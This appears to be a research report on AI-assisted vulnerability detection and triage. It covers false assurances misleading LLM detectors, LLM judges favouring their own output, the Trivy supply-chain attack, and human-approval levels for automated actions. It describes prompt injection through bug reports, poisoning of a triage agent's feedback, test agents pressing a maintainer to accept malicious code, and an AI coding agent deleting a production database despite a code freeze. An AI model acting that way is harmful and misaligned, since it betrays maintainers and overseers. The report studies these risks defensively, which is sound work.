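Liu and Gao found an average asymmetry of 0.13 in their first four configurations, but they devised the measure after seeing those results. They then wrote down their hypothesis and planned analysis before running seven new models. The average asymmetry for the new models was 0.16, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24, and six of the seven had a positive value. The exception, kimi-k2.6, flagged most functions regardless of the notes. Liu and Gao published the plan only after collecting the data, so outsiders can't confirm when it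 was written.

In the new models, false assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by 0.11 on average, and false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 0.06. A tendency to flag everything could explain why false alarms caused almost no shift, but not why they caused a negative one.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. On the main set, qwen-plus appeared immune to false assurances, but on a later set its detection fell by 11 points. The drop for deepseek-chat shrank from 11 points to 6 on that set and was no longer significant. When Liu and Gao pooled the sets, each model had lost about 8 points. That figure is probably a better guide than the largest drop in any configuration, which was 19 points.

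The models were given short C and C++ functions in isolation, mostly with extended reasoning switched off. None of the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An agent that can open other files might check more claims, or it might find more notes to rely on. Liu and Gao expect real mistaken guarantees to be harder to refute than theirs, which a model can disprove from the function alone. Because they constructed the notes, the study can't show how often a production analyser gives a false guarantee.

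### Instructions failed and a separate check helped

Liu and Gao tried the obvious remedy of telling the model not to trust its notes, by relabelling each guarantee as something "to verify". This worked best of the first four remedies they tested, but most of the gain disappeared on new functions. They had chosen the best of the four on the same 83 functions they used to measure the gain, so some of the original improvement was probably luck.

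| Remedy | Model | Functions | Detection with false assurances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel guarantees as claims to verify | deepseek-chat | Main set | 64% → 82% |
| Relabel guarantees as claims to verify | deepseek-chat | New set | 38% → 45%, not significant |
| Check claims in a separate call | deepseek-chat | Development set | 59% → 72% |
| Check claims in a separate call | deepseek-chat | New set | 54% → 66% |
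| Check claims in a separate call | qwen-plus | New set | 78% → 84%, not significant |

Printing the cited line next to each claim didn't help either, even when the line plainly contradicted the claim. For gpac, the prompt would have shown `return -1;` next to the claim that the code checks `pps_id`.

The remedy that worked was to check claims in a separate model call before the audit. This call receives the function and a list of claims, quotes the code each one depends on, and marks the claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear. The auditing model then gets the surviving notes and a list of the claims that the code contradicts. Leaving out the refuted claims raised detection by 6 points on the development set, less than including them did. When the code contradicts a claimed check, the auditor also learns where a check may be missing.

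Liu and Gao finalized this method before testing it on 300 new pairs. It recovered 12 points for deepseek-chat, which found 23 flaws it had previously missed but no longer found six others. Accuracy with true notes stayed the same. For qwen-plus, the method recovered 6 points and detection with true notes fell by 5 points, but both changes could be due to chance. The method doubles the number of model calls, so a team should test it on its own models before paying for it everywhere.

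Instructions sometimes help. Li and colleagues told Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to avoid dismissing real bugs and to keep any warning it was unsure about. It still dismissed 11 of the 40 real bugs, down from 18, and removed almost as many false alarms as before.

The model can also audit the code before it sees any notes, then reconsider. Elastic's second reviewer works in a similar way. On the development set, auditing first raised deepseek-chat's accuracy with true notes by 5 points but did little against false assurances. Liu and Gao did not test it on new functions.

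### Do models favour their own work?

A model may also accept a mistake because it made the mistake itself. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and judge the summaries. Each model favoured its own summaries over those by other models and by people. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries with 73.5 per cent accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries better, the models' preference for those summaries grew.

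GPT-4 reversed 25 per cent of its choices when the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, and Llama 2 reversed 89 per cent. The researchers averaged the results over both orders to correct for this.

A judge can also prefer its own answers because they are better, or pick them by chance when it doesn't know which answer is right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) points out that many early studies covered few models or drew the judges and the models they judged from the same pool, which made it hard to tell why judges preferred their own answers.

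Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reran four earlier studies with a control. Where the judge had given a wrong or inferior answer, they replaced it with an equally poor one from another model. If the judge chose the replacement just as often, its original choice wasn't evidence of self-preference. About half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. In a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5 per cent and other models' wrong answers a higher one. Some self-preference was real, though, and on open-ended questions Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own inferior answers by 23 percentage points.

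How a pipeline asks for the judgement also matters. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write patches for software bugs and rate them. In a fresh conversation, GPT-5's ratings scored 0.99 at separating its working patches from its failing ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.92 when GPT-5 wrote a patch and rated it later in the same conversation, and to 0.89 when it did both in one response. The drop came mainly from high ratings for wrong patches. Simply telling a model that it had written a patch made little difference.

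These tasks were simpler than a long vulnerability search, and the ratings were of patches, not findings. Even so, a team that asks its detector "are you sure?" in the same conversation is probably using the weakest form of review. Starting a fresh conversation is an easy improvement, though the same model still has the same weaknesses. Switching to a sibling model may not remove the preference either, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which judges favoured other models from their own family.

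### Rechecking the "safe" verdicts

A "safe" verdict from an early layer therefore needs more checking than an alarm, but many pipelines do the opposite. In *QASecClaw* (2026), for example, an AI filter reviews a scanner's alarms. If the model call fails or returns unreadable output, the system keeps the whole batch of alarms. This protects real flaws when the filter breaks down, but not when it wrongly dismisses an alarm in readable output. The filter also can't catch flaws the scanner missed.

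Explicit guarantees are the easiest to recheck. GitHub's Taskflow Agent already records a file and line number for each claim, so a separate call could check whether the line supports the claim. A line number isn't enough evidence by itself, because Liu and Gao's false assurances also had one. The check should also cover guarantees that a model adds itself. Xiong and Zhang found that their agent sometimes dismissed real flaws because it inferred protections that didn't exist. If a pipeline saves the explanation for such a dismissal, the next reviewer receives a false assurance.

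For memory errors, a static analyser can sometimes prove a guarantee. Li and colleagues spent about 50 cents and ten minutes per warning on this with EVIDENT. But even a correct guarantee may apply to only one build. One of their kernel warnings was false only because the build they analysed had an option switched off, so the guarantee would need rechecking for a build with that option on.

If an early layer reports nothing, later layers have no claim to check, and rereading all the code it cleared would repeat its work. A team can instead reread only its most exposed code, such as libmural's image decoder, using a second detector that hasn't seen the first one's verdicts.

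## What happens when a reviewing tool is itself attacked?

A second detector may catch a flaw that the first one missed, but it is also one more program that someone can attack. Attackers who take over a reviewing tool can do worse than make it miss flaws, because these tools often have access to passwords, private code and the machines that build software.

### What each layer exposes

Reviewers have to read text written by strangers. This is a particular problem for language models, which receive their instructions and the material they review as one stream of text. A report to libmural's maintainers could include an instruction to rate the flaw critical, and a model reviewing the report might follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

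Many tools also hold credentials, the keys and tokens that programs use as passwords. Many run inside the build system, the automated service that tests each change to a project and often publishes its releases.

| Layer | What it takes in from strangers | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | Contributed code | Any keys within reach in the build system |
| Fuzzer | Contributed code, which it runs | Control of the machine it runs on |
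| AI detector | Contributed code and comments | Private code and unreported flaws |
| Validator | Findings and proofs of concept, which it may run | Unreported flaws and control of the machine |
| Bug bounty agent | Reports from anyone | Unreported flaws and the company's account on the platform |

Attackers need to compromise only one of these tools to steal credentials. If an organisation uses ten tools, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that attackers compromise at least one that year is almost 10 per cent.

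### How attackers altered Trivy

Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security, looks for vulnerabilities and unsafe settings. Many projects run it in their build systems through two GitHub Actions, one that installs the scanner and one that runs it.

According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers used stolen credentials on 19 March 2026 to publish a malicious version of the vulnerability scanner Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's scanning action, and all seven labels of its installer, to their own code. Projects normally refer to an action by its version label, and GitHub looks up the code that the label points to, so projects using the redirected labels ran the attackers' code in their next build without having changed anything. Microsoft (2026) notes that the release information showed no visible change.

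The malicious code stole passwords, cloud keys and other secrets while the real scan ran as usual and gave users the results they expected. Measuring Trivy's precision and recall that evening would not have revealed the attack.

### Why the first clean-up failed

The attack had begun in late February, when attackers exploited a mistake in the settings of Trivy's build automation and stole an access token. Aqua's team disclosed that incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials over a few days rather than all at once, according to the project's GitHub advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026). During that time, the attackers could have used a token that still worked to steal the new ones.

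This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Boost Security first reported that Aqua had never replaced the main stolen token, then corrected itself because failed automated jobs suggested Aqua had replaced it around 28 February. Mandiant, a company that investigates breaches, thought the credentials had come from somewhere else, such as a business partner or an engineer's personal computer, according to CyberScoop's *Experts warn of a ‘loud and aggressive’ extortion wave following Trivy hack* (2026). If so, replacing everything at once might not have been enough, because the attackers could have stolen the new credentials from the same place.

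The second clean-up was also incomplete. Aqua Security dates the containment to about 20:38 UTC on 19 March, but lists the altered scanning action as available until 05:40 the next morning. On 22 March, the attackers used a separate set of stolen credentials to publish two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a site that distributes ready-to-run software. The same day, someone made internal Aqua repositories public.

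Users therefore could not easily tell whether they were affected. The project's advisory lists two periods of exposure on Docker Hub, while Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) gives a single one from 19 to 23 March. A cautious team would use the longer period.

### Who was affected

Within days, Mandiant knew of more than 1,000 affected online software environments. Its technology chief, Charles Carmakal, said the number might grow by another 10,000.

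The European Commission's case is better documented. The Commission received a malicious version of Trivy through its normal software updates, according to CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions. On 19 March, the attackers obtained a key that let them manage other Commission cloud accounts. The first alerts came five days later.

The attackers copied about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, including names, email addresses and some email content, related to the websites of 42 Commission clients and at least 29 other EU bodies. A different criminal group published the data on 28 March. The Next Web's *Hackers breached the European Commission by poisoning the security tool* lists ENISA among the bodies possibly affected. ENISA is the agency that now receives manufacturers' reports of exploited flaws.

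The compromise also spread to other software. LiteLLM is an open-source library that connects programs to language models. Its maintainers believe attackers reached it through Trivy, which the project used in its automated security scans, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Two malicious versions of the library were available for about 40 minutes on 24 March. People who used LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected because the image specified the exact version of each component.

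Even organisations that barely used Trivy had extra work. A small number of Apache projects included it, but according to the Apache Software Foundation's *Trivy Security Incident*, the foundation disabled every outside action it had allowed on the basis that GitHub listed the action's creator as verified. It also warned projects that their builds might fail.

### How people noticed

In *Trivy Compromised a Second Time*, Sharma (2026) describes how a monitoring product from his company, StepSecurity, detected the attack in several open-source projects. The product records which internet addresses each build step contacts and flags new ones. Trivy's scanning steps had begun contacting a site whose name was a misspelling of Aqua's. StepSecurity has an interest in publicizing the detection, but the network records are public.

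The monitor could detect the attack because it didn't depend on Trivy's output. A second scanner that only checked the project's own code for flaws would probably have missed it. But an alert about a connection may come after the attacker has the secrets.

Some users also noticed the malicious version and were discussing it on GitHub, under Aqua's announcement of the February incident, when the whole discussion disappeared. One user suspected the attackers had deleted it to slow the response. After someone opened a new discussion, at least 17 bot accounts posted bland praise within one second, burying the warnings.

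### Which defences would have helped?

Aqua removed the malicious releases, repaired or deleted the labels, and revoked credentials. It also tightened permissions, reduced its use of long-lived tokens, and began adding signed records of how each release is built. These records can expose a forged release, but the project's real release automation produced the malicious Trivy version of 19 March, so users would also have to check which source code went into it.

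Aqua and CERT-EU both advise projects to identify an action by its commit hash, a fingerprint calculated from the code and its history. Different code has a different fingerprint, so redirecting a label has no effect on a project that uses the hash. This is good advice, but it failed in two situations:

- Versions of the scanning action from before 9 April 2025 fetched the installer by its label. Users who had fixed the scanning action to one of those versions could still receive the malicious installer.
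- In k8gb, a project hosted by CNCF, an update bot proposed replacing the old fingerprint with that of the malicious code. The build system ran the proposed change.

A fingerprint guarantees that the code hasn't changed since someone chose it, but that person or bot may have chosen malicious code.

GitHub also lets projects lock their releases, but it is less clear how much that helped. One label of the scanning action, 0.35.0, was not altered. Aqua Security gives two explanations, that the lock protected it and that the attackers skipped it because it already pointed to the code they were copying. GitHub showed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered labels too, and Aqua warns users not to rely on it alone.

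Waiting before installing an update can help. Aqua's commercial product never included the malicious version because it adopts open-source releases later, after a security review. The malicious release was available for about three hours, so a one-day delay would have avoided it. Such a delay would fit within the three days CISA gives federal agencies to fix the most urgent flaws. But a delay protects users only if somebody else discovers the problem in the meantime.

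Restricting the scanner's access seems the most reliable defence, because it works even if nobody notices the attack. According to Sharma, the malware could read only the GitHub secrets that the affected workflow used. A scanner has to read code but does not need a key that controls an organisation's cloud accounts.

### Containing a triage agent

Elastic designed its bug bounty pipeline assuming that any single defence might fail. It considers prompt injection the most likely attack, since anyone can submit a report.

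Elastic's agent can't take any external action. It saves its analysis to storage, and separate software posts it as an internal comment. If a report tricks the agent into approving a reward, Elastic pays nothing until an engineer agrees. The manipulated analysis may still mislead the engineer, because it looks like the agent's usual analysis. Elastic also counts its second AI reviewer as a defence, but that reviewer reads the same report, including any hidden instructions.

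Elastic says it also keeps its HackerOne credential in the separate software, so a compromised agent can't impersonate the company there. But elsewhere it describes the environment where the agent analyses reports as having access to that credential. If that is correct, the separation is much weaker.

Even under the stricter description, the analysis machine holds a key for using Claude, and the reproduction machine sometimes holds one for Elastic's cloud service. Elastic keeps these keys in memory and never writes them to disk, so an attacker can't find them in leftover files. However, the Trivy malware could read secrets from memory.

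Analysis and reproduction run on separate virtual machines, each of which shuts down within 30 minutes. The machine that runs a stranger's test steps has no access to the full collection of reports. If malicious code escapes from the test, it can't stay on the machine for weeks, as attackers did with their access to Trivy, but it could still steal a key within 30 minutes. Every new machine starts from the same prepared copy of the software, so a malicious tool built into that copy would be on all of them.

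The container that runs the test steps has no internet access, which makes it hard to send out stolen data or download more malicious software. Other traffic leaves through a single filtering proxy. However, when a test needs to download packages, Elastic gives the product being tested limited access through the proxy. The filter is also less useful against data sent through a permitted service. If the Trivy malware couldn't reach the attackers' site, it could try to use GitHub, which many build systems have to contact.

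The agent doesn't learn from incoming reports. Elastic sets the agent's instructions in advance and keeps nothing on the machines between runs. This prevents someone from gradually changing the agent's judgement with a series of misleading reports. However, the agent repeats its mistakes until a person updates the rules, and those rules already reflect past reports written by strangers.

Elastic plans to feed engineers' decisions back into its system, which would make the system easier to correct but also easier to manipulate. Suppose engineers have accepted 10 of 40 reports (25 per cent) about one type of flaw. Someone then submits 60 worthless reports of the same type, and the engineers correctly reject them all. The acceptance rate falls to 10 per cent. Because the system requires stronger evidence where that rate is low, it could become too strict with the next genuine report, even though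 no engineer made a mistake. Elastic could reduce this risk by having a person approve each change to the rates.

Limits on memory, processing power and running time prevent a test from using a machine for something like cryptocurrency mining, but not a flood of reports. Each report costs Elastic about $2 to analyse, so 10,000 reports that got past HackerOne's filter would cost about $20,000. Elastic hasn't published results from deliberate attacks on its pipeline, so there is little evidence of how well these defences work together.

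### A maintainer who refused

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported that test agents had pressed a real open-source maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer rejected the code.

Human review worked in this case, and the person had the authority to refuse. But one refusal can't show how reliable maintainers are. If maintainers accepted half of all such requests, there would be an even chance that the first one approached would refuse. It also doesn't show how someone handling 20 to 40 AI-written reports a week, like the Node.js maintainer, would have responded.

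The agents also needed a way to contact a person outside the test. A rule like Elastic's, which lets an agent write only to internal storage, would have prevented the contact, and the maintainer would not have had to refuse.

The maintainer could refuse the agents because they needed approval. The attackers who altered Trivy didn't need it, because they already had credentials for publishing releases. They never added the malicious code to the project's main branch, where a maintainer reviewing changes might have seen it.

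## Which decisions need a person, and can that person still judge independently?

The maintainer who refused the test agents' code had one decision to make, but a triage pipeline involves thousands. If a person had to approve each one, the team would lose most of the time that automation saves, so it has to choose which decisions a person makes. It also needs to know how much protection that person adds once an AI system has given its answer.

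### What remains with people

Ghanem concedes that a second opinion doesn't automatically have to come from a human, because when two models tend to make the same mistakes, a static analyser or a fuzzer can often provide an independent check. Ghanem still keeps three functions for people.

One is the authority to decide what the software should do. Every tool checks code against a stated requirement, but none can establish whether that requirement is right. A model can draft libmural's threat model, but the people responsible for the library have to decide whether it should be safe to use on files from untrusted sources. They may decide badly, but Ghanem claims only that nobody else is entitled to make the decision.

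Accountability also stays with people because current rules hold a named person or company responsible for an AI system's risks, though Ghanem accepts that the law could change. Naming someone doesn't make a particular verdict more accurate, but a person who expects to answer for a decision may take more care over it.

The power to halt the pipeline matters most after an attack. Attackers who compromise the model behind the pipeline also compromise every check that uses that model, so something independent of that model must be able to stop the pipeline. A separate program can do this, but a person has to set its thresholds and decide whether to trust it.

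A person can do all three without approving individual actions. Whether an action also needs approval depends on the action.

### Five criteria and five levels

Ghanem judges each action by five criteria:

- **Consequence:** how much harm a wrong action would do.
- **Reversibility:** whether someone can undo the action, and how quickly.
- **Time-criticality:** whether the action has to happen sooner than a competent person could review it.
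- **Verifiability:** whether a check exists that is independent of the system taking the action, preferably one without a language model.
- **Adversarial exposure:** whether attackers can influence the information behind the decision, or whether the action changes the models and detectors themselves.

Ghanem gives reversibility the most weight. In a publicised trial in 2025, an AI coding agent deleted a live production database despite a declared code freeze. The data could be recovered only because the platform had a snapshot.

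The criteria determine the highest level of autonomy that an action may have:

| Level | Who acts | When Ghanem allows it |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | A person, perhaps with information from a machine | For any action |
| L1, advisory | A person, after a machine proposes something | No independent check exists, and the harm could be serious or attackers can influence the inputs |
| L2, approved | The machine, once a person approves that particular action | The harm could be serious or hard to undo, and there is time for an informed review |
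| L3, bounded | The machine, within limits that a person set in advance; a person can stop it and audits a sample | There is no time for review, and the action is reversible or independently checkable; or it misses only one condition for L4 |
| L4, full | The machine; people hear about it afterwards, if at all | The harm is low, undoing it is automatic and fast, an independent check exists, and attackers have little influence |

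Some changes always require a person's decision, whatever the criteria say. These include rewriting the threat model, widening the limits on a machine, replacing a model and switching off a security control.

Each organisation decides what counts as "serious" or "fast", so two careful teams could put the same action at different levels. Ghanem describes L3 as a level for reversible actions, but its conditions would also allow an irreversible action that was urgent and checkable. Limiting L3 to reversible actions seems safer.

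### Applying the criteria to four decisions

Ghanem rates patching and isolation directly. The same rules also give an answer for closing reports and disclosing flaws:

| Decision | Harm if wrong | Can someone undo it? | Time for review? | Independent check? | Can attackers influence it? | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a report as invalid | Serious if the flaw is real | Yes, if anyone notices | Yes | Rarely | Yes | L1 |
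| Publish a flaw | Serious | No | Usually | Only that the flaw is real | Yes | L1 |
| Merge a patch into libmural | Serious | Slowly | Usually | For some errors | To some extent | L2 |
| Isolate a hacked server | A limited outage | Yes, if the team has tested restoration | Often not | Sometimes | Yes | L3, otherwise L2 |

A person should decide whether to close a report. Anyone can reopen a closed report, but nobody does so without some reason to suspect a mistake, and a failed test rarely proves that code is safe. HackerOne's agent closes some reports as not applicable by itself, which is more autonomy than these rules would allow.

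Duplicates are easier to judge. If the fix for an earlier report also stops the new proof of concept, the team has evidence that doesn't depend on a model's reading of either report. A machine could close such duplicates at L3 while a person audits a sample.

Publishing a flaw is irreversible, and a proof of concept can't show who should hear about it first. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes a plan that OpenAI proposed after a two-month response to flaws in PHP, the language behind many websites. In the plan, AI models attack the proposed fix and look for related flaws, and maintainers make the final decision on which organisations get early access. They consider each organisation's role in protecting others, how long it needs, and whether it can keep a secret. There is usually time for this, since even the European Union's 24-hour deadline for reporting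 an exploited flaw is long enough for a person to read the report.

The right level for a patch depends on where it will run. Ghanem would let a machine deploy a patch at L3 if deterministic tests and automatic rollback exist. The photo site could meet that standard by trying the new libmural on a few servers first. The library's maintainer can't meet it because there is no way to withdraw a release from a printer.

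Approval doesn't catch every bad patch. Trail of Bits and OpenAI run a programme to repair open-source projects, in which engineers test the changes and maintainers decide whether to accept them. According to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026), Trail of Bits found 21 regressions (things that had stopped working) among more than 130 merged changes. Sixteen affected what the software does, one its speed, and four its build or tests. Trail of Bits says none weakened a security protection, but the company was reviewing its own work.

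Waiting for a person's approval does the most harm when a compromised server needs to be isolated, or disconnected from the network. Suppose the photo site's monitoring detects an intruder on its thumbnail server at 3 a.m. Disconnecting the server would stop new thumbnails for a few hours, but waiting for an engineer could expose every customer's photos. The site should let the automated system disconnect the server without approval, provided that the site has tested how to bring the server back. It should also limit how many servers the system can disconnect, because an attacker who learns what triggers isolation could use it to shut down the whole site.

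Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that AI systems triage almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts before analysts see them. The company is also connecting some detections to limited automatic responses, but people remain responsible for high-impact decisions.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask people to approve

Both companies sell tools that find flaws and propose fixes, and both place the approval step at the patch stage. Anthropic's *Claude Security* describes a scan followed by adversarial verification, in which Claude tries to disprove each finding. The remaining findings come with severity and confidence ratings. Anthropic prepares each patch as a separate branch of the code, and no patch ships until someone approves it.

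OpenAI's closest equivalent tries to reproduce each flaw in an isolated environment before showing it to anyone. It then proposes a patch, which a person can turn into a request to change the code. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security*, the tool never changes the code automatically. OpenAI also advises customers to run its AI code reviewer on the patch, though this check is not very independent. In both products, the customer's team can edit the threat model and so keeps authority over what counts as a flaw.

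OpenAI's newer product, Defense Factory, also takes findings from other companies' scanners. Engineers still review and test its patches before merging them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026).

These steps correspond to L2, with two gaps. Ghanem wants the reviewer at that level to form a judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation, but here the reviewer starts with a patch and a finding that a machine has already validated. Approval also comes after verification has filtered the findings, so customers can reject a bad patch, as intended, but can't overrule the dismissal of a real flaw that never reached the dashboard.

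Human reviewers also have to keep up with the volume of code. At Anthropic, engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and Claude writes about 80 per cent of what the company merges. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that engineers are still responsible for final approval. If each engineer spends as much time on approval as before, each line gets about an eighth as much attention as it used to.

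Marcelo Oliveira, a vice president at GitHub, says in Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix* (2026) that the company is accountable for the quality of the fixes it suggests, and that customers decide what to merge. He doesn't think a company should turn thousands of old alerts into thousands of patches overnight. GitHub groups the fixes into campaigns and lets the customer set the pace. This makes the reviewer's work manageable, but old flaws stay open longer.

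### The case for removing the approval step

OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* argues that fleets of AI agents can exploit flaws long before defenders who keep a human in the loop can find and patch them. Some of OpenAI's own results support this. In mid-October 2026, its pipeline reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities within 30 hours and built 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine. The headline of The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026) calls these patched flaws, but OpenAI's figure counts exploits. If a person needed half an hour to check each reproduced vulnerability, checking them all would take 862 hours, or about 22 working weeks.

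Ghanem answers the speed argument by having a person decide in advance which reversible actions the machine may take immediately in an emergency. This works for isolating a server, but less well for patches, because a maintainer can't test every possible fix in advance and a flaw stays open while its fix waits for review. Speed is a poor argument for letting a machine close reports, because a report left unread for a day does no more harm than one a machine wrongly closes within a minute.

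People also disagree about severity scores, and they can make the same mistakes even when they work separately, as Knight and Leveson's students did. OpenAI reports a false-positive rate of 0.81 per cent for its internal Defense Factory after runtime testing, and says it rolled back only 0.53 per cent of the fixes.

Those are good results, but they are little help in estimating how many flaws were missed. OpenAI reproduced 19.5 per cent of its findings at runtime. Of 1,000 findings, that would be 195, including one or two false alarms if the 0.81 per cent rate applies to that group. The company doesn't say how many of its other findings were real. A low rollback rate is also weaker evidence than a search for regressions like Trail of Bits's, because people roll back a change only when they notice a problem with it.

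Models can be inconsistent too. Ghanem cites an experiment in which trivial renaming changed GPT-4's verdict on code in about one case in six. GPT-4 is an old model, but GitHub still warns that two runs of its newer system can produce entirely different results.

A less accurate second reviewer can still help if it makes different mistakes. Ghanem expects the mistakes of a person and a model to overlap less than those of two models, partly because altered inputs that reliably fool a classifier have much less effect on people. But nobody has measured the coincident-failure ratio between human and AI reviewers of vulnerabilities.

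The last argument is that machines have already found and patched flaws without help in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. Ghanem accepts this and would let machines fuzz software, attack isolated copies and deploy patches gradually under L3 or L4. But experts later rejected many AI patches for the contest's flaws, even though the patches had passed the automatic checks, and wrong patches in a contest aren't installed on users' devices.

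The commercial examples rely more on human review than the argument suggests. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* cites the finance company Ramp, whose agents fixed about 100 issues in six days, with people reviewing the changes. In OpenAI's Linux pipeline, researchers review the exploit, the patch and the severity before anything goes to a maintainer. During its internal sprint, OpenAI had people check small batches at first and automated more of the work only as it came to trust the results. It still has people review consequential changes.

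The evidence supports requiring fewer human approvals for reversible actions that a team can check. It doesn't yet support removing people from decisions like closing a report, where mistakes stay hidden. Whether people make those decisions well is a separate question.

### How automation changes people's decisions

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they accept wrong advice, as when an engineer accepts a tool's verdict that a real flaw is a false alarm. They make errors of omission when they overlook problems that the machine didn't flag, for example by never examining a file because the scanner reported nothing there.

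Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where software has long suggested diagnoses and prescriptions. In a 2012 systematic review, Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt started with 13,821 papers from several fields and kept 74. They pooled the studies with suitable data and estimated that wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 11 to 44 per cent).

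If clinicians would get 20 of 100 cases wrong without the software, wrong advice in all 100 would raise that to about 25. This is a moderate effect, and most of the research found that the software improved decisions overall. But clinicians can usually examine the patient as well as read the advice. A security engineer who reads a fluent explanation of unfamiliar code may have less evidence to check it against, so the 26 per cent increase may not carry over to triage.

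Software developers showed a similar problem in a 2023 study by Neil Perry and colleagues. The 47 participants worked on security-related programming tasks, some with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Ghanem calls this the one direct measurement of people supervising an AI author. But the participants were writing code with an older model, so the study doesn't show how an analyst in 2026 would treat a finished verdict.

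Experience may not protect much against automation bias. In a review that Ghanem cites, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found it in experts as well as novices and concluded that training and instructions don't reliably prevent it. People monitored a system less carefully when it was consistently right, and regained some vigilance when its reliability varied. In a separate review, Goddard is more hopeful about training and also lists emphasising people's accountability among the measures that may help.

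A good explanation isn't a dependable remedy either. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make people rely on an AI system more, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone. A confirmed flaw with a proof of concept meets that condition, because the engineer can run the file and see the crash, but a dismissal usually doesn't. For example, to check the claim that libmural always limits an image's width, the engineer has to look at every route into the library, which is most of the original work.

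### Why the order matters

Suppose an AI reviewer sees 100 real flaws and wrongly dismisses 10. An engineer then judges the same 100. In this invented example, reading the AI's verdict first makes the engineer more accurate but less useful as a second reviewer:

| | Missed among the 10 the AI dismissed | Missed among the 90 the AI kept | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer judges first | 2 | 18 | 20 |
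| Engineer reads the verdict first | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Judging alone, the engineer misses 20 per cent of the flaws in each group, so only two flaws escape both reviewers. After reading the AI's verdicts, the engineer misses half as many flaws overall because the AI is usually right, but six flaws now escape both reviewers. The engineer's judgement now depends on the AI's, so their mistakes have positive covariance. The coincident-failure ratio rises from 1 to 6 because the engineer misses 60 per cent of the flaws the AI dismissed but only 10 per cent of all flaws.

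The better order depends on what the team does next. If the engineer's first answer is final, reading the AI's verdict first is better because the team misses 10 flaws instead of 20. Judging first is better only if the team also investigates disagreements. In the example, the engineer and the AI would disagree about 26 real flaws, eight that only the AI dismissed and 18 that only the engineer dismissed. A second look could catch all 26, leaving only the two that both missed, but the team would also have to investigate disagreements about false alarms.

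Experiments give qualified support to having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared ways of presenting AI advice in a study with 199 participants. Three designs forced people to think before relying on the AI, including one that asked for a decision before showing the recommendation. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a busy team may well look for ways around such a step.

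In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested the effect of answering before seeing the AI's advice, with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right, so deciding first can also make people reject good advice. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion, the step that makes independent judgements valuable. Recording an answer first did not lengthen the task.

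Neither experiment involved software flaws. Ghanem lists the effect of the order as a hypothesis to test, and suggests ways for a team to monitor its own reviewers. The team can record how often reviewers commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's, and plant known flaws to see how many they catch. It can also compare how often reviewers overrule the AI with how often the AI is wrong. If 5 per cent of the AI's dismissals are wrong, an engineer who has reviewed 400 of them should have overruled about 20, and one who has overruled none probably isn't checking them.

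Judging a case before seeing the AI's analysis can take much longer in triage than in reading an X-ray. Elastic's pipeline saves time because engineers start from the AI's analysis, and requiring an independent judgement on every report would lose that saving. A team can instead require one for a random sample of reports.

### Auditing the dismissed findings

A random sample of dismissed findings shows whether a filter is losing real flaws. Suppose 1 per cent of the dismissals are wrong. Each randomly chosen finding then has a 99 per cent chance of being a correct dismissal, and the chance that all n checks find nothing wrong is 0.99ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one mistake, the team needs:

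0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

It therefore takes 299 checks. The number rises quickly for rarer mistakes:

| Share of dismissals that are wrong | Checks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Suppose a company's filter has dismissed 10,000 findings, and a person needs half an hour to check one properly. Checking them all would take 5,000 hours, or between two and three years of one person's work. Checking the sample of about 300 would take about 150 hours.

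The saving is much smaller for a team with fewer findings. If a team had 1,000 dismissals and ten were wrong, it would still have to check 258 of the 1,000 to have the same chance of finding a mistake. That takes 129 hours, compared with 500 for reviewing them all.

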